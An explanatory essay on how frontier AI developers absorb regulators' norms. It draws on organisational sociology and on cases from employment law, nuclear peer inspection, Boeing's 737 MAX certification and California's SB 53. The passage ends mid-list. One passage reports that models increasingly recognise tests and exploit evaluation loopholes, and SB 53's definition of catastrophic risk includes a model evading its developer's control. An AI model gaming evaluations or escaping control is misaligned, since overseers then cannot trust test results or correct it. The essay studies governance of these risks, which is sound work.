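# How AI developers take on the norms of their regulators

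## What it means to absorb a regulator's norms

Norm absorption happens when a regulated organisation adopts its regulator's categories, vocabulary, thresholds or idea of what is enough. Sociologists have described versions of it since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and ordinary businesses. It is more recent among the companies that build the largest AI models. They began publishing their own safety commitments in 2023, when hardly any law dealt with the dangers they covered. Laws, codes of practice, government testing and public contracts followed, and some of the companies have since rewritten their commitments to use the terms of these outside standards.

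A developer can meet an outside standard in two ways. It can treat the rule as a minimum and keep pursuing its earlier aims, or it can come to treat the rule as the aim, so that its staff stop asking whether a model is safe enough and start asking whether the filing is complete. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart for a long time, because both kinds of developer publish the same documents on the same dates. The difference becomes visible only when the rule requires less than the developer had publicly promised before the rule applied, and keeping that promise requires a sacrifice. The second way is not always worse for safety, since a modest rule with a deadline and a penalty may achieve more than a promise the company never kept.

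### What the developers had promised

The main form of original commitment is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models. If one reaches the threshold, the developer protects the model's weights (the learned numbers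 that anyone could copy and run) from theft and limits what users can do with the model. Under the stricter policies, it stops work if those measures fall short.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR found nine elements common among them, though not every framework contained all nine. All twelve covered safeguards at release, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for holding back a release. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing that draws out a model's full ability. The commitments that would burden a developer most were thus among the less common ones. The update procedures also let every company change its commitments later.

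Governments became involved before any of this was law. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu.ai among the first sixteen, alongside the American leaders Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

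Under these terms, the commitments are voluntary and each company decides for itself what is intolerable. METR counted twelve published frameworks some ten months after the French summit, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had produced none that it counted. The signatories still made a promise to governments, and that promise is part of their original commitment. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February 2026 that most risk management in the field was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal duties. The leading examples are California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

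### How outside norms get in, and where they stop

Why should a company grow to resemble what its regulator expects? The standard answer comes from DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, who wanted to explain why organisations in one field look so alike. They called the process isomorphism and separated three mechanisms:

- Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Influence runs from the authority to the firm: a legislature requires a published framework, so the firm publishes one.
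- Mimetic isomorphism is a response to uncertainty. Influence runs from firm to firm: a new AI company that does not know what a good framework looks like copies the one that a larger competitor wrote.
- Normative isomorphism comes with professions. Influence runs from a shared training and job market into firms and agencies alike: the same few hundred specialists move between company safety teams, research groups and government institutes, and take their idea of good practice with them.

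Only the coercive route needs a regulator. If ten developers end up with near-identical documents after a law takes effect, the law may have caused it, or the developers may have copied from one another's websites. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many empirical studies misread such similarity between organisations, treating it as the cause of a practice's spread when the theory had meant it as a possible result.

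Isomorphism concerns an organisation's form. An older paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), examines whether that form affects the work. When a society comes to regard certain offices, procedures and professions as the proper way to do something, organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures work, while organisations without them look negligent. Organisations also begin to describe themselves in approved vocabulary, which earns them the benefit of the doubt. Meyer and Rowan count this change in language among the most important effects. But the general procedures conflict with the particular demands of daily work, so the organisation decouples the two. It keeps the formal structure on display, lets practice follow other rules, and keeps inspection to a minimum because inspection would reveal the gap. For example, a company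 needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them, and hospitals count patients treated but avoid data on patients cured.

In decoupling, a firm writes an outside norm into its documents but does not carry it into practice. Meyer and Rowan expected this to be rare where customers can easily judge the product and common where nobody can, as in research and development units. The safety of a frontier model seems similarly hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even a diligent developer may not know how dangerous its product is. The theory would therefore predict a lot of ceremonial compliance in AI companies, but it does not predict bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who commit themselves to a formal structure often try hard behind the scenes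 to make things work, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

Organisational drift is another process, and it can happen without outside influence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers judged the damage an acceptable risk, and that judgement became the baseline for the next one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In a decoupled organisation, practice departs from an unchanged standard, whereas in drift the standard itself changes, in small steps that each look reasonable. An outside rule may hold the standard in place, or it may give the organisation a convenient lower standard to settle on.

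### Capture, and how it can turn into a loop

In regulatory capture, influence runs the other way, from the firm to the regulator. In the classic version, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep newcomers out. Later work also covers rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, a law that serves the public is not capture, even if companies lobbied for it.

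In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2014) argues that money and job offers, the obvious channels of influence, leave much unexplained. He begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. This put Citibank under the law of South Dakota alone, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Corruption isn't needed to explain this, since one can sensibly argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper. Kwak asks why the sensible argument that won was so often the industry's.

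His answer is cultural capture, in which regulators side more readily with people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He describes a visit in 2010 by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a man who worked for the bank's regulator, thinking he was one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

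Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Norm absorption, which is nearly the reverse of cultural capture, is hard to prove for the same reason. A safety manager who spent three years at a government institute may sincerely bring its sense of what is enough to a company without being told to, and no document will show it.

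The evidence on regulatory capture in AI is early and consists of opinion. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 sessions, direct advocacy in 13, and cultural capture through status in seven. Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none rather than excessive ones.

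The two directions can form a loop. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own goals and procedures into society as rules. For example, car makers work on the legal definition of a satisfactory car, and school administrators try to turn their new curricula into government requirements. Frontier safety frameworks have followed a similar path. Companies wrote them from 2023, governments collected promises to write them in 2024, and SB 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with one, including its thresholds. When a company then edits its framework to fit the statute, that step on its own is absorption, but the norm it absorbs came partly from the industry. (A related idea, legal endogeneity, concerns courts and regulators that accept firms' compliance forms as the meaning of the law.) Commitments can be lost in this loop. If companies had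 promised ten things and the statute included only six, a company that rewrote its policy to match would drop four and could still truthfully say that it was following the law.

### One lab, one rule, four responses

In a hypothetical case, a lab has promised to review its safety policy every three months. Problems arise at random times between reviews, such as a safeguard that stops working or a threshold that no longer fits the newest model. The lab notices them at the next review, so the average delay is half the interval, or one and a half months. A new law then requires one review a year, with an outside auditor who checks that it took place.

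A lab that has promised a review every three months may keep that interval after a law requires only a yearly one, in which case the law just adds a minimum. It may relax to the yearly review. It may keep the three-month promise in its voluntary policy but promise only a yearly review in its compliance framework, a separate document written to satisfy the law. Or it may tighten the interval to two months, because an outsider now reads the results and the lab does not want the ones on file to be out of date.

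The split is the hardest to judge because it depends on which document the staff follow in a busy year. Suppose they hold the March and December reviews every year and skip the two between. The gaps between reviews are then nine months and three months. A fault that arises at a random time has a three-in-four chance of falling in the long gap, where the average wait for a review is 4.5 months. In the short gap, the average wait is 1.5 months. The overall average is 3.75 months.

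| Response | Reviews held per year | Average delay | Longest delay | What the auditor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old interval | 4 | 1.5 months | 3 months | One review |
| Relax to the law's interval | 1 | 6 months | 12 months | One review |
| Split into two documents, skip two reviews | 2 | 3.75 months | 9 months | One review |
| Tighten to every two months | 6 | 1 month | 2 months | One review |

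All four labs comply fully with the law, so an auditor would report the same result for each, even though the average delay differs by a factor of six between the best and worst labs.

The table rests on the generous assumption that the lab kept its promise before the law came. Suppose it had really been holding a review every eighteen months or so, without anyone outside knowing. Its average delay was then nine months, and a yearly review that somebody checks cuts this to six. The lab's practice has therefore improved, even though its written policy is weaker by a factor of four.

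### Telling absorption from its rivals

Suppose that the lab's new policy does say twelve months. The law may have caused the change, but so could cost, competition or learning. If a review occupies ten people for two weeks, holding three fewer reviews a year saves sixty working weeks. A rival may review once a year and ship sooner. Or the lab may have learned from its own reviews. Perhaps seven of the last eight changed nothing, and the eighth mattered only because a new model had just come out, in which case tying reviews to new models would be better than tying them to the calendar. Learning should be considered seriously as an explanation, since all twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for revision. These causes can also work together, and a company that already wanted to cut costs can use a law as justification.

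Five kinds of evidence help show whether a company changed its practices because of a rule, though none is sufficient by itself. The first is timing. A change that precedes any draft of the rule cannot come from the rule. But bills circulate for months before they pass, so the change should be compared with the date on which the company could foresee the final text.

Matching wording is better evidence, provided that the regulator used the words first. The Code of Practice uses the term "systemic risk tiers". If a developer that used to write about "Critical Capability Levels", as Google DeepMind has, switched to "systemic risk tiers", it would plainly have taken the phrase from the Code. The word "threshold" is not evidence of such borrowing, because the companies were using it before California legislated. Numbers are often better evidence than words. Cost-cutting alone might have led the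 invented lab to choose nine months or fifteen, so its choice of exactly twelve suggests that somebody consulted the statute.

The reason a company gives for a change, usually in a change log or blog post, deserves some weight, but it can easily mislead. A company may cite the law to excuse a cut that management wanted, or say it has learned something when it only copied the minimum requirement. Evidence of changed practice, such as which tests the company runs, whether it holds back releases and whether it lets auditors in, is far more useful but much harder to get. Without it, nobody can distinguish a company that has absorbed a norm from one that displays the norm but has decoupled it from its practice.

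The last kind of evidence is comparison with firms the rule doesn't cover, such as developers too small for the statute or companies that declined to sign a code. If those firms made the same change at the same time, competition or shared learning is the more likely cause. But firms outside a rule also copy firms inside it, which is DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic route, so the law may have had a real effect even if the two groups don't differ.

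### What counts as stronger or weaker

A change strengthens or weakens a commitment relative to what the developer had promised before, and it can do so through four features of the promise: scope, threshold, consequence, and outside verification. Scope is which models, dangers, and stages of development the promise covers, and how often it applies. A promise that used to cover models in internal use and now covers only released ones is narrower. The threshold is how dangerous a model must be before any duty applies, so raising it weakens the commitment. The consequence is what the developer must then do, from filing a report to halting development. Outside verification is whether anyone outside the company can find out if it did so, and whether it faces any penalty for a false statement.

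A single revision can strengthen one of these features and weaken another. This is probably normal once a law is involved, because legal duties tend to be enforceable but narrower than voluntary promises, which tend to go unchecked. There is no formula for trading one feature against another. A lab that replaces four private reviews a year with one audited review has lost scope and gained verification, and whether its models are any safer depends on how many of the four reviews it actually held.

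## Employers, nuclear plants and aircraft makers

Laws on frontier AI are so new that nobody can yet show whether a model became safer because its developer rewrote a policy, but older industries have decades of outcomes. American employers responded to a vague civil rights law by designing their own procedures, which judges came to accept as evidence of compliance. Nuclear operators set up a private inspection body that demanded more of them than the government did. Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and two of the aircraft crashed.

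### How employers' procedures became the meaning of the law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not define "discriminate", and it gave no list of steps that a fair employer should take. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers filled the gap. Under her theory of legal endogeneity, which she set out in full in her book *Working Law* (2016), the meaning of such a law comes partly from the organisations that have to obey it. The process has several phases:

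1. The statute is vague, so an employer cannot know in advance what would satisfy a court.
2. Professionals interpret it. Personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the law requires and how likely a lawsuit is, and they tend to recommend remedies that they would run themselves.
3. Procedures spread. Employers adopt written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, partly because other respectable firms have them. The procedures take on the values of the business. A grievance officer may, for instance, treat a complaint of discrimination as a clash of personalities and arrange a transfer.
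4. Judges defer. They see the same procedures in most large firms and begin to treat a firm that has them as a firm that obeys the law.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises the book as arguing that the procedures appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it in practice. Up to the third phase, this is ordinary decoupling. Edelman adds that the authority stops checking the practice behind the procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court turned something like this reasoning into doctrine for one kind of case. If a supervisor had harassed an employee but had not fired or demoted her, the employer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that she had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

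Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power, and when the legal theory required a ruling on something about the organisation that nobody could observe. A staff handbook, for example, is easier for a judge to examine than a manager's motives.

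Deference also seems to have affected who won. Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of opinions from the same 35 years in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. Employers did much better when judges took the mere presence of such procedures as a sign that no discrimination had occurred. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since employers with grievance procedures may discriminate less and so deserve to win more often.

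In *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014), the political scientist Sharon Gilad argues that Edelman's model has lawyers and personnel managers drive the process and practically ignores how government agencies shape the meaning of a rule. She studied Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative of Britain's Financial Services Authority whose central term was about as open to interpretation as "discriminate". She found that the agency's staff and the firms' professionals each promoted a reading of the regulator's concerns. The two sides sometimes agreed and sometimes fought over these readings, and the outcome affected how the firms put the rule into practice.

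Gilad and Edelman can both be right, because they studied different authorities. A judge usually sees a firm once, after the harm, and relies on the evidence the parties bring, whereas a supervisory agency can reject a firm's first answer and return the next year. Gilad studied a single case in British finance, which cannot show how often agencies use that power. But the case suggests that an authority can avoid deferring to a firm's interpretation if its staff keep contesting it.

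### Which programmes changed who became a manager

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, used workplace data to test whether the procedures did any good inside firms, which court opinions cannot show. Larger private employers must send the federal government an annual count of their staff by race, sex and type of job. The researchers took a random sample of these employers' workplaces and asked personnel managers when each workplace had adopted or dropped any of seven diversity programmes. The final data covered 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

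The statistical model compares each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between firms, such as one firm's long-standing commitment to diversity, cannot produce the result. The outcome is the odds that a manager belongs to a given group, meaning the group's share of management divided by everyone else's share. If white women hold 13.2 per cent of management jobs, the odds are 0.132 divided by 0.868, or about 0.152. A 9 per cent rise in the odds, to about 0.166, would raise their share to 14.2 per cent.

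| Programme | Workplaces with it in 2002 | Odds for white women | Odds for black women | Odds for black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
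| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | 19% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | 11% | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

These effects are modest in absolute terms. In the average firm that set up a committee, the share of black women in management rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The broadest gains came from affirmative action plans, committees and full-time staff, all of which make a particular person or group responsible for the result. Training, the most common programme that the government did not require, had no positive effect on any of the three groups.

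Making a person or committee responsible also made some of the weaker programmes work. Where someone was responsible, black women's odds of being managers were about 35 per cent higher with a mentoring programme than without one. Otherwise, mentoring made no clear difference to them. Training helped white women only where someone was responsible. Black workers' odds of being managers fell by about 1.5 per cent with each additional general personnel rule, such as a job description, pay grade or promotion ladder.

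Being covered by a rule seems to matter less than being checked for compliance. Companies with federal contracts fall under presidential orders on affirmative action, but Kalev and colleagues found that holding a contract did not by itself raise the odds for any of the three groups. (Their model counts the written plans separately, so some of the orders' effect will show up there.) After a federal compliance review, the odds rose by about 8 per cent for white women and black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by 15 per cent for white women and by 3 to 5 per cent for black men and black women. Earlier studies had found that black employment grew faster at federal contractors in the 1960s and 1970s, and that this advantage shrank from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was deregulating.

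In an older study, the economist Jonathan Leonard examined 3,091 contractors that had written affirmative action goals. Almost no employer met these wildly optimistic goals, but the goals still had a positive effect on hiring. A company can therefore fail to keep a commitment and still do more than it would have done without one.

The model behind these results controls for stable differences between firms, but not for changes in a firm's commitment to diversity. A new chief executive who cares about diversity, for example, might both appoint a committee and promote more women. The government's category of "management" also starts just above first-line supervisors, so the gains may have been limited to its lowest ranks. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later analysis of more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin again found good results for task forces and mentoring,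 but "paper" policies often had adverse effects.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that membership is voluntary and that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the founding as an unusual step, because the industry oversees INPO but also gave it the authority to press for change at any member company.

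Members help develop the performance standards, but INPO has the final decision, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Teams that include staff from other utilities then inspect each plant. INPO gives the plant a rating, which affects its insurance premium, and keeps the report confidential. If the plant does not fix its problems, INPO escalates the matter within the company, as far as the board. Executives have lost their jobs because of this pressure, which can also lead a utility to shut a plant down. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

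INPO's stated goal is excellence rather than compliance with regulations. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nuclear firms therefore took on a standard stricter than the law, set by a body that their competitors helped to run.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's main study of the subject, describes a "communitarian" form of regulation and judges it a surprising success. Rees explains that utilities accepted it because they believed another accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about the NRC, gives more weight to financial incentives. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, which made them one another's insurers.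 He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, plants have little real choice about joining.

The NRC also backs up the institute by licensing the plants and checking that they follow federal rules, so a utility that ignores its peers still has to deal with a government agency. Chief executives and industry officials tend to give the NRC's role less weight. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success, and the article plays down federal authority and penalties. This view suits the industry, and nobody can test it, because no American plant has ever had INPO without the NRC.

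Performance did improve greatly. A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the industry's capacity factor, its actual output as a share of the maximum possible, had been above 90 per cent for three years, Claims Journal reports. But the capacity factor is an indirect measure of safety. Emergency shutdowns lower it, so a well-run plant scores better, but an operator who kept a reactor running despite a warning sign would also score better until something broke. Unplanned shutdowns are a closer measure, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who modelled INPO's influence in 1998 concluded that its work had reduced them.

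The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. Roughly a hundred reactors running for some 45 years make about 4,500 reactor-years. If serious accidents averaged one per 4,500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 37 per cent.

Other causes could account for part of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979. Operators gained decades of experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. Competition in electricity markets made every idle day more expensive. The baseline was probably also unusually low, since 1980 was a year of repairs and new requirements. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who is INPO's head of industry strategy, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and lists several other industry bodies alongside INPO. Because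 every utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as Kalev and colleagues could compare workplaces with and without committees.

Most of the praise also comes from people inside the system. INPO is close to its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), in which the country accounts for its nuclear safety to other governments. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. Keeping reports confidential probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the ratings are as tough as everyone says.

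### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The FAA must approve every new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it. It has never had enough staff to check everything, so for more than fifty years it has appointed qualified people in industry to do part of the work. In 2005 it created a broader programme that lets a company hold this authority and run a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design met federal rules.

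It makes sense for the FAA to delegate some reviews to manufacturers, because their engineers know the aircraft better than any official. The FAA intended to delegate reviews of well-understood, low-risk designs and to examine new or critical ones itself. How the company described a system therefore mattered a great deal, because a system that looked familiar would get less scrutiny.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, whose size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, until the pilots lost control. All 346 people on board died.

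The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

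In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as "a new function", there might be "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Two years later, another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

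Pressure on the representatives is well documented, partly by Boeing itself. In an internal survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's enforcement investigations had already found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing. In a settlement of December 2015, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two top managers of its delegation unit would not advocate for the company. In October 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general had published an audit titled *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process for Organization Designation Authorization*. The FAA still certified the MAX in March 2017.

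Boeing's norms of cost and schedule also prevailed inside the FAA. FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the FAA's certification service said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. The committee calls this regulatory capture.

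Several representatives did raise the right concerns inside Boeing, so they had not simply adopted the company's views. They even raised the two problems that later proved fatal, repeated activation and faulty sensor data. But their concerns did not reach the FAA. In some cases no rule required a representative to pass safety information on to the agency, and Boeing didn't have to share the ten-second test result either.

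The case also shows that a company can use a regulator's categories without sharing the regulator's purpose. Boeing's staff understood exactly what the FAA meant by a new function, and they worded their documents so that MCAS would not look like one. Boeing's own design guidelines stated that MCAS should not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft. MCAS was certified even though it did not meet these guidelines. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which may well be true, but compliance did not prevent the crashes.

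The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's account, and its language is often prosecutorial, though the documents and dates it cites are harder to dismiss. A more serious limitation is that the investigators examined delegation only at Boeing. American aviation became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. Delegation became dangerous when Boeing was under heavy commercial pressure and the FAA had lost track of which systems it needed to examine itself.

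### What separates the three industries

The three industries differ first in whether anyone could measure the result in time to act on it. Nuclear plants regularly produce figures on output and shutdowns, long before any meltdown. Crashes are a clear measure of aircraft safety, but they are rare and come too late. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and Boeing did not disclose the early warning it had from a 2012 simulator test. In employment, annual staff counts existed all along, and they eventually allowed Kalev and colleagues to separate useful programmes from useless ones. But a judge had to decide why one person did not get a job, for which no measure exists, and in those cases the written policy was most persuasive.

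Inspection also differed, even where the inspectors came from the industry. The nuclear industry pays for INPO and lends it staff, but an evaluator from one utility does not depend on the managers of the plant he is rating. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. Employers under civil rights law mostly had no inspector at all. Only about 15 per cent of the yearly observations in the study by Kalev and colleagues came from workplaces that had ever been through a federal compliance review.

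Shared exposure is rarer than measurement or inspection, and it is probably the main reason competitors in nuclear power were willing to police one another. An employer that loses a discrimination case pays for it alone. When governments grounded the 737 MAX, the costs fell on Boeing, its suppliers and the airlines that had bought the plane. Airbus, whose competing A320neo had put Boeing under pressure, had no comparable reason to want a say in how Boeing tested its software.

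Firms also have to believe that their fortunes depend on one another, and new firms may not. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO was in talks with a dozen other companies, and one of the nine, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Another, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet settled how to oversee very small reactors. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and they have not seen the savings that persuaded the older utilities. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut back its inspections of power plants, which Nieh justifies partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

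## California's frontier AI law and the companies that helped shape it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, but lets them decide most of what they promise in it. With this single statute, the legislature did something similar to what American judges did over several decades, when they came to accept employers' own procedures as evidence of obeying the law.

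### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter than SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes both bills in detail. Staff prepared the analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before SB 53 became law.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut down the whole system. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned its release if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards and updated the list of covered models.

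Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a working group for a report on how to regulate frontier models. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation in June 2025.

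SB 53, also by Wiener, was meant to put that report into law. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee passed an early version by ten votes to none. The bill then lost many of its stricter terms "to address opposition concerns", according to the staff analysis.

| Term | SB 1047 | SB 53 as the committee first passed it | SB 53 as enacted |
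|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Size test | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer's revenue over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million for the full duties |
| Who can change the law's scope | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

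Other cuts removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. The ban on false statements gained an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The staff analysis attributes the cuts to the opposition as a whole, not to particular opponents. The opponents on record were business associations. Some, such as the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, three of these groups thanked the legislature for changing the level of detail required in frameworks. This is the closest the analysis comes to recording a successful request. The letter also asked for at least 60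 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and freedom to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction, none of which is in the enacted law.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on SB 53 in its own name, and it supported the bill. OpenAI, whose position changed over time, is listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent, but that does not show that it was neutral. Experts told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that larger companies may have more say in what the associations argue. A company can therefore stay silent while its association objects, although this does not show which companies supported the associations' letters on SB 53.

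The governor's stated reason for the veto doesn't explain the law he signed. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with high revenue. His working group had cautioned against tests based on a company's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The trade groups quoted this passage in their letter, but the bill's revenue threshold still rose fivefold. It seems to have mattered more that SB 53 doesn't prohibit any releases, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited some.

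### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

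The law deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
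- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something in that way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

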